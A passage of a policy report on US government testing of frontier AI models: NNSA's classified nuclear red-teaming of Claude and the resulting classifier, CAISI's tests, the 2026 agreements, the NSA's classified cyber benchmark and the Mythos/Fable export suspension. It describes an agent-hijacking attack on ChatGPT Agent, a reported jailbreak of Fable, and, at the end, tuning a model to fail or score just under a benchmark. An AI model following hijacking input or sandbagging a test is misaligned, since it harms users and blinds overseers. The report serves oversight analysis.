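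The government relied on this doctrine in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had pieced the article together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine. Language models also combine scattered public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think that a model's answer could well count as Restricted Data. They suggest that even a model's weights might count, if anyone could extract such an answer from them. No court appears to have decided either point.

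The Department of Energy's rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register without giving details. Basic science and most information about civilian reactors are presumed unclassified, so a company does nothing wrong when its model explains nuclear fission.

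These rules still keep uncleared testers from doing the most important part of the test. Anyone can ask a model textbook questions, but testing whether it could help build a weapon requires questions that separate a workable answer from a faulty one, and the answer key is Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code, people normally cannot access such data until the government has investigated their character, associations and loyalty and found that their access would not endanger national security.

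A cleared expert cannot help the company informally, either. Under the regulations, people with access must not confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature, because doing so would reveal which of many public claims is true. Marking a model's answer as correct would have much the same effect, so the grades can be as sensitive as the answers. A company that tried to write its own exam by trial and error might produce Restricted Data without recognizing it.

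### Bringing the model to the questions

Testers cannot send classified questions to a commercial server that lacks approval for them, so the model has to run on an approved system. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Presumably a full copy of Claude, including its weights, ran there on machines that sent nothing back to Anthropic. The government would then hold the company's most valuable asset, and the company would not be able to see what the testers asked.

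NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had announced in June 2024. The tests were part of a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Both models were already on sale to the public when Axios reported on the tests in November, so the pilot could have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model but not to prevent its release.

Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has described how the testers handled their records, but the regulations give a good idea. Until a trained reviewer has decided whether a record contains Restricted Data, staff must protect it at the highest level it might need. The reviewer compares the record with a classification guide, a written list of what is classified. If no guide covers the point, the question goes to the department's director of classification, and staff treat the record as at least Secret while they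 wait. Because harmless facts can become classified in combination, a model that combines facts in unfamiliar ways could produce answers that no guide covers, each of which might need a decision from the director. Restricted Data also has no automatic declassification date, so a transcript from 2024 could stay classified indefinitely.

The access rules also cover the contractors that run the national laboratories, which must promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from any employee the government has not investigated and approved. No statute gives Anthropic's own secrets comparable protection at the laboratories.

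Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, which looked back on the progress of 2024, said that the company's models still fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them to raise national-security risks substantially. This was the developer's own view and covered several kinds of risk at once, so it is weak evidence of what the NNSA found about nuclear weapons.

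### A safeguard made from a list

Anthropic's engineers could not build a safeguard from findings they were not allowed to read, so they needed something useful from the tests that could safely be shared with them. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team". The list was very likely unclassified, because Anthropic applied it to ordinary commercial traffic and meant to share its approach with other companies. The Department of Energy's regulations recommend a similar separation for documents, with the Restricted Data moved into a classified addendum when it is important to give the public as much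 as possible.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. They had to test it without the NNSA releasing classified material or Anthropic exposing its users' data. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated several hundred artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

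| Material | Who produced it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in a secure environment | Anthropic | NNSA |
| Red-team questions and detailed findings | NNSA | Apparently only cleared people |
| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA | Anthropic |
| Artificial prompts and the classifier's labels | Anthropic | NNSA |
| Corrections to the labels | NNSA | Anthropic |
| Real user conversations | Claude's users | Anthropic only |

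This exchange worked because the NNSA could share useful indicators without revealing the secrets behind them. Anthropic had to take the list on trust. If the NNSA had left out an important indicator because it revealed too much, Anthropic's engineers would probably not have known.

### What the test of the classifier measured

In the test on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged no benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 prompts.

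Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were concerning, but these figures imply about 73%. All the errors were missed detections, which made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If the set had only slightly more than 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the concerning ones.

Eighty benign conversations are weak evidence that a classifier rarely flags harmless users. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. If 100,000 real conversations touched on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were truly concerning, a classifier with that error rate might catch about 95 of the concerning ones but would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Real traffic contains far more curious students than weapon builders, so the false-alarm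 rate largely determines how useful the classifier is.

The prompts were artificial as well. The same two organizations supplied the indicators, examples and labels, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier had learned the organizations' own distinction. It was a weaker test of how the classifier handles users who phrase things in ways neither organization expected. Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" after it began running the classifier on a percentage of conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the artificial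 test, although Anthropic did not say how many of the red teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, made a more basic objection. As reported in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she called the company's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to keep it from revealing. The *Progressive* case counts against the strongest version of this argument, because Morland did not need secret documents to write something the government considered dangerous. Testing could show whether Claude can do what Morland did, and the NNSA's testers presumably have at least part of the answer. Outsiders do not, so they cannot tell whether the classifier addresses a serious danger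 or a remote one.

### Delays and other developers

Classified testing is slow, partly because equipment is limited. In its case for money from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, the NNSA stated that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, a $28.4 million investment began in December 2025. The NNSA is to divide it among AI infrastructure, wildfire monitoring and software for radiological emergencies, so the share for testing models may be small. Developers now release new models every few months, so if an agency needs a year to test one or two, its results will mostly describe models that have already been replaced.

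The arrangement also depended on good relations with Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. At the time, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported. The dispute was unrelated to the nuclear testing, but a ban on using Claude would make it hard for the NNSA to test the model. It is unclear whether the testing continued.

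Much less is public about nuclear tests of other companies' models. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The forum has a program on nuclear risks that draws on its members' expertise. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases material only after careful review by specialists, so other developers may have done similar work without publishing it. Zhang and Henderson warn that private conversations with the government may suit a few large companies but not the smaller ones that will reach the same capabilities later. They want published thresholds and a clear process for everyone.

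It is unclear how far the agencies got with the classified chemical and biological tests that the 2024 memorandum required them to plan. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Much of the relevant knowledge is in open scientific journals, so uncleared specialists can write and grade many useful questions, as the center's partners did for its chemistry benchmark.

### When the company holds the secret

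The NNSA already held the nuclear secrets, and a statute had established its right to keep them. Anthropic needed only enough guidance to recognize a dangerous conversation, not the secrets themselves. Both wanted the same result, since Anthropic had no commercial interest in helping anyone build a bomb. Classification also allowed the test to include experts who knew the right answers, which would not otherwise have been possible.

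Most of this is reversed for acceleration data, because the company holds the secret and the government wants to learn it. A classified room would protect a company's figures from theft, but the cleared officials in it would have no known correct values to check them against. The company's own researchers best understand how much a model speeds up research there, and they need no clearance to read their own records. The company may also prefer a particular answer, because a high figure could attract investors or regulators and a low one could reassure the public.

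Anthropic's collaboration with the center and its British counterpart is a closer comparison. The company gave both of them access to the confidential classifiers that protect its models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found weaknesses before and after release, and how Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. Deeper access improved the testing. Anthropic could also publish some of the findings after fixing the weaknesses, whereas the NNSA's testers could not have published a dangerous nuclear answer at any stage.

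The idea of a derived product partly carries over. An agency could keep a company's research records secret and publish only a range, for instance that AI had made the company's research between two and three times faster. But the NNSA could correct Anthropic's labels because it had its own knowledge to check them against. Someone who receives only the range has nothing to check it against. If the company calculated the range, the agency can't check it either until its staff can examine the records and question the people who keep them.

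## The agreements of 2025 and 2026 that allow classified testing

Anthropic arranged its nuclear tests directly with the NNSA. Since May 2026, the center's agreements with five developers have provided another route to classified testing. In June 2025, the Commerce Department had limited the center's work to a short list of security risks and told it to lead unclassified tests.

### A shorter list of risks

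When Commerce Secretary Lutnick refocused the center in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors some risks over others, because it is much easier to show that a model breaks into a practice network than to show that a model which speeds up research today will lead to a dangerous model in two years.

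President Biden's 2024 memorandum had also asked the center to test how far models can act on their own and whether they can build other dangerous models, but Lutnick's departmental list included neither. The memorandum apparently stayed in force until June 2026, about a year after the list left out these tests. It is unclear whether the staff continued testing for AI that builds AI during that year.

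In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a set of policy recommendations that included more than a dozen tasks for the center. It kept the focus on security but lengthened the list of weapons. The table compares what the center was to look for in American frontier models under each of the three documents.

| Risk | Memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
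|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No, left to the Energy Department | Not named | Yes, with expert agencies |
| Explosives | Not named | Not named | Yes, with expert agencies |
| Models acting on their own | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Models that build dangerous models | Yes | Not named | Not named |

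The plan does not mention AI that automates AI research, although a few passages come close. NIST was to lead efforts to measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks" in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. Officials could use much the same methods to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but they would have to add AI companies to the list of fields. The White House also wanted automated laboratories for chemistry, biology and other sciences, and promised in the introduction to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". That phrase could cover almost anything, and the plan gives the center no task based on it.

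Several of the other tasks brought the center closer to the intelligence agencies. It was to help collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, help write standards for data centers that could resist the most capable foreign states, and advise on a standard for the intelligence agencies' own AI systems. It was also to work with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees.

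The White House also justified testing American models by arguing that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in those models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On that view, the center's score for an American model is also a forecast about foreign ones. Intelligence agencies would want such a forecast and might want to keep it secret from rivals.

### Testing ChatGPT Agent

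The center's best-documented test of an American system in 2025, that of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, apparently involved no classified material. The agent operates a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. The person may be logged in to email or other accounts during the session, so an attacker who takes over the agent can reach those accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's staff received early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. In July 2025 they found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

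The center's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a technique that feeds the agent misleading material so that it follows the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. The staff had also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for weaknesses. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws useless, but OpenAI, in its first-hand account, says the center's staff did.

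The center reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It could do so because its engineers could read the report. If an official had classified the report, the center could have told only cleared employees who needed to know, and those might not have included the people who maintain the product.

OpenAI published its account on September 12. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on September 25, a three-paragraph notice that refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings. Even without classification, then, readers depended on the tested company for the results. The public knows how many flaws there were, what an attacker could have gained and how quickly OpenAI acted, but not how many attempts the 50% figure is based on or whether the center had criticisms that OpenAI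 left out.

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, the center's British counterpart, deeper access for a separate project on biological misuse. The British testers received unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI doesn't mention classified premises for either project, so a company can evidently show a government some of its most sensitive systems under ordinary confidentiality and publish a fair amount afterwards.

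This openness has limits. OpenAI could describe the two flaws because it had already fixed them. Some hacking tests might also need secret material, such as software flaws that only the government knows about or the methods of a foreign intelligence service. Those tests would have to take place in a classified environment, as the nuclear tests did.

### The announcement of May 5, 2026

In his 2025 statement, Lutnick complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". By May 2026, his department was expanding a testing program that it justified mainly on national-security grounds. Axios called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* discussed Lutnick's complaint alongside the agreements and concluded that the center's core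 function had stayed largely the same.

Both views are partly right. Lutnick did not strictly contradict himself, because he had objected to regulation and the agreements are voluntary. He had also promised in the same statement to keep AI systems secure. The political mood had changed more than the center's job had. In the month before the announcement, an Anthropic model called Mythos, which the company described as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, had alarmed governments, banks and utility companies, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release.

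The agreements are not public, so outsiders have to work from NIST's announcement, which consists of four short paragraphs and a quotation. The announcement is still public despite a reported order to withdraw it. In 2024, a NIST spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" as the reason for withholding the first two agreements (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024), and NIST does not appear to have published any version since.

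NIST first announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined. Tom's Hardware described the five partners as all the major American frontier labs, which leaves out Meta. One small office can now receive confidential material from five direct competitors. This allows it to make comparisons that no company could make alone, but it also means a careless or disloyal employee could do more damage. Each company presumably wants a promise that its data will not reach the other four, either directly or through a tester who later takes a job with one of them. The announcement includes no such promise, though the agreements may include one.

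The companies have added few details. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on adversarial testing, including shared datasets and workflows, and includes the company's promise to share what it learns. It does not mention classified testing. Google declined to comment further, News Ghana reported.

NIST also announced that it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the secretary's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits what a spokesperson told Axios, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* interpreted them as earlier deals with the three new partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been sending the center models for well over a year. It is not publicly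 known whether the new terms apply to material they sent under the old ones, or whether the 2024 agreements already allowed classified testing.

Giving the government access to its models was especially awkward for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower guardrails on autonomous weapons, and that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The Defense Department and its NSA both belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, so unless Anthropic negotiated an exception, officials from the department it was fighting in court could help examine its unreleased models.

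NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of still-unreleased state-of-the-art models. The center had published detailed reports on only a few. NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation, so the total could include more than 40 models or far fewer, each tested in several subjects. The unreleased models probably came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the only developers with announced agreements before then.

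The unreleased models matter for acceleration data because a company can use a new model in its own research long before selling it, and may never sell it. By testing such a model, the center can learn what it can do while the public does not know it exists. The test would still not show how much time the model saves the company's researchers.

Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. In a remote test, the developer can monitor the traffic and cut it off. But if such a version ran on an isolated classified system, as Claude presumably did for the NNSA, the government could hold a copy of a frontier model with few or no safeguards. The announcement does not cover whether the government must delete the copy when the test ends, or whether an agency that finds the model useful for its own hacking may keep using it.

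Evaluators from other agencies "may participate" in the tests and "regularly provide feedback", which are different levels of access. A specialist who gives feedback might see only a set of questions or a summary of scores. One who participates might question the model directly and read every answer, which clearly involves the developer's confidential material. The agreements may require the center to ask the company before bringing in another agency, or may let the center decide.

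Officials above the center may also see the data. In October 2026 Channel NewsAsia carried a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months earlier, which would be shortly before the announcement. The two were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy and had signed the Action Plan, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the report is right, companies that thought they were dealing with a measurement agency were also dealing with the president's staff. Whether either man saw a developer's data is unknown.

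The broadest clause, which has attracted little attention, covers information-sharing. NIST said this is meant to give the government a clear understanding of "AI capabilities and the state of international AI competition". A company's figures on how much its models speed up its research would help with both, so an official could reasonably ask for them under this clause, though nothing in the announcement obliges the company to provide them. NIST also said the agreements are flexible enough by design to keep up with advances in AI. The center and a company may therefore be able to add these figures to what they share without signing a new agreement or telling the public.

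According to NIST, the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This wording shows that the agreements allow such tests, but not that anyone had scheduled one, so Nextgov/FCW went further than NIST when it wrote that the models "will be tested" there. NIST's wording also does not specify who may attend for the company. Microsoft and Google already sell cloud services for classified government work and employ cleared staff, so they could probably follow a classified test of their own models more easily than a developer with few cleared employees.

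### How an unclassified mission fits with classified tests

Lutnick's instruction for the center to lead unclassified evaluations remained in place throughout. The House Science Committee (2026) repeated it in the charter for a January hearing, four months before NIST announced agreements that support classified tests.

The mission sets out which tests the center leads, while the agreements set out what a developer will permit, so the two mostly do not conflict. The center can negotiate access to a model, run its own unclassified tests and leave the classified ones to an agency equipped for them, much as Biden's memorandum divided the work.

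A more literal reading also reconciles them. A classified environment is a place, and work done there does not automatically become classified. The center's staff could ask a model unclassified questions on a classified computer, perhaps because the developer wanted its weights on a well-guarded machine. Someone would still have to review the answers before they left the building, but the evaluation itself would be unclassified.

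The center may now lead classified tests, and the word "unclassified" on its web page may be out of date. The Action Plan gives this some support, since the White House put the center in charge of evaluating national-security risks without limiting it to unclassified work. But the White House also told the center to collaborate with agencies that have the relevant expertise, and no public record shows the center leading a classified test of a frontier model.

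If other agencies lead the classified tests, an intelligence agency could examine a developer's model even though the developer signed its agreement with a standards agency. The center could arrange such a test but be unable to publish the results.

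## The National Security Agency's classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the new agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives the NSA a testing role that does not depend on the center. It sets up a classified benchmark for deciding which commercial models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early, and it puts the NSA's director in charge of that decision.

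Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the draft he rejected would have given the government 90 days with a model. An early unsigned version reportedly made the review mandatory. Tom's Hardware described the order as a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In April, a preview of Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

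### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the following process.

1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
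4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although several news reports said it comes before public release. A bank or a power company might therefore use a covered model for weeks or months before the public can. The period can last at most 30 days, and Section 3 gives the NSA no way to delay a release if its testers need longer.

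Designation does not ban a model, and one that finds software flaws quickly is useful to the people who have to repair them. In Section 2, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Trump left the details to later negotiation, and Ropes & Gray (2026), an American law firm, advised developers to examine them before taking part. The terms on use may matter most, since they would determine whether the NSA could use a model for its own hacking. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose model leaked would have to rely on a written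 agreement or on statutes such as the Trade Secrets Act.

Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the limit applies only to that section. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved every power agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

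### The NSA director's decision

The text is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. One sentence requires the agencies to determine the threshold, and the next assigns "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and no one is assigned to apply it to individual models. Ropes & Gray and most other commentators read the second sentence to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model, a more practical reading.

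On either reading, NIST has a smaller part than the security agencies. The three departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, while they build the benchmark and the framework. For the determination, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST is not on that list, and the order does not mention the center. The NSA's director can still ask NIST's opinion, but nothing in Section 3 requires the NSA to look at the center's results, even if the center has tested the same model in the same month under its own agreement with the developer.

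The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could run much of a company's AI research but was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall below the threshold. Such models are probably rare because both skills depend heavily on writing and debugging software, so the models that speed up AI research most are likely to meet the threshold too. But their scores would not show how much they speed up that research.

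The testers might learn more by questioning the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". The answers would reveal something about a company's research methods, though nobody has reported that the government asks for acceleration data. The service also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

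### What Memorandum 11 adds

Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the order, gives the NSA further work with AI companies. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence were to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3, 2026, to protect the companies' most advanced technology. One threat the White House named is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming, sharing of threat intelligence, help with vetting employees and better security for data centers.

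By the same date, the Defense Department (again through the NSA's director) and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, for review by the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director. The agencies may then publish the methods "where appropriate". Another task was to start exchanges through which the defense, energy and intelligence agencies can share data and models across separate secure networks. The terms on which a company had provided an unreleased model would determine whether the model could end up in such an exchange.

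The White House also wants national-security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". The NSA is therefore likely to use AI companies' models while also judging how dangerous those models are and helping to protect the companies' secrets. An agency that wants a strong hacking model for its own operations may not be the most impartial judge of whether others should have it.

Another provision tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows waivers of up to a year for purposes that include "test and evaluation arrangements". Officials could therefore keep testing a company's models after they stopped buying from it. This became a practical question in June, when parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, one of the strongest hacking models, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose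 Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). At the time, the agency was supposed to be designing a test for such models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed.

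The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Export law also covers "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so the directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government has not published the letter, so it is unclear which regulation it cited.

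The government's reasons are publicly known mostly through Anthropic, which objected to them. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company wrote that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the government's informant was Amazon.

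Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's evidence. But if the account is accurate, the standard was extremely strict. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), he said in a letter seen by Reuters that the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards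 and releases for these models and future ones.

No public account describes a role for the center in the suspension. The center may have helped test Fable before launch, since Anthropic wrote that "the US government", the British institute and private organizations had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It may also have done the analysis that Lutnick mentioned, since it is his department's testing unit. If it did, its staff supplied the technical basis for what amounted to a government approval, even though the center's agreements with developers are voluntary.

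Lutnick's word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the spirit of an order that disclaims preclearance. There is probably no legal conflict, because the department acted under export law and Section 3(c) limits only Section 3. The suspension also did not follow from a designation under the order, because the NSA's benchmark did not exist yet.

The episode probably made the scheme less voluntary in practice. Developers deciding whether to show the government a model now know that officials can force the model off the market without a detailed explanation. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action might affect companies' compliance. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI did so, but said that such an access process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive,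 Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

When Trump signed the order, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the choice of trusted partners against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was in such a conflict. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain designations, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products. Nothing public shows that the dispute caused the export controls, and Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. But because the government kept its evidence secret, it could not show the public that the dispute had played no part.

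### The framework of August 2026

The White House met its August 1 deadline. On August 3, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

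Trump had told the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". But Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the August 4 meeting. Officials may have consulted the companies without showing them a draft. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which presumably include the center's, so little in it may have surprised the companies.

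The table gives what was public by mid-October.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What do the tests measure? | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Which models do they cover? | Reportedly only the strongest models from US developers |
| What is the threshold? | Secret |
| Who takes part? | No official list; OpenAI says it submitted its Astra model |
| Which models has the NSA designated? | None named |
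| How does the government choose trusted partners? | No published criteria |

Participants do not have to identify themselves, and neither they nor the government must publish results. Altman volunteered in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". He also said it was important to work with the US and British safety institutes, so the center may be involved in the reviews, though he did not describe its role. Anthropic very likely takes part too, since the commitments Lutnick listed when he lifted the export controls included the company's promise to work with the government on future releases. It is unknown whether the NSA has designated Astra or any other model, and a designation might be classified.

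The White House's legal basis for withholding the framework is also unclear. Trump called for a classified benchmarking process, but his order does not make the framework classified. Neither Exemption 4 nor Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act fits well, because the government wrote the document and describes it as final. An official could classify the framework, but it would be easier to justify classifying a description of the tests than a rule on how a company applies.

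Opposition grew over the following weeks. Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). By September 3, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

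Developers that publish their models' weights arguably need to know the threshold in advance more than anyone, because they cannot take the weights back. A company that sells access to a model can restrict that access later, as Anthropic did within hours.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13. One unanswered question listed in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the US government's 30 days were exclusive, the British institute's testers might have to wait until that period ended.

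### The case for a secret threshold

A published benchmark would help attackers, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from it which kinds of attack the NSA takes seriously and which it does not test for. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the order, accepts part of this argument. Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

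Secrecy also makes the test harder for developers to game. A company that knew the questions could train its model on them, or train it to fail them. Knowing the threshold would let the company adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

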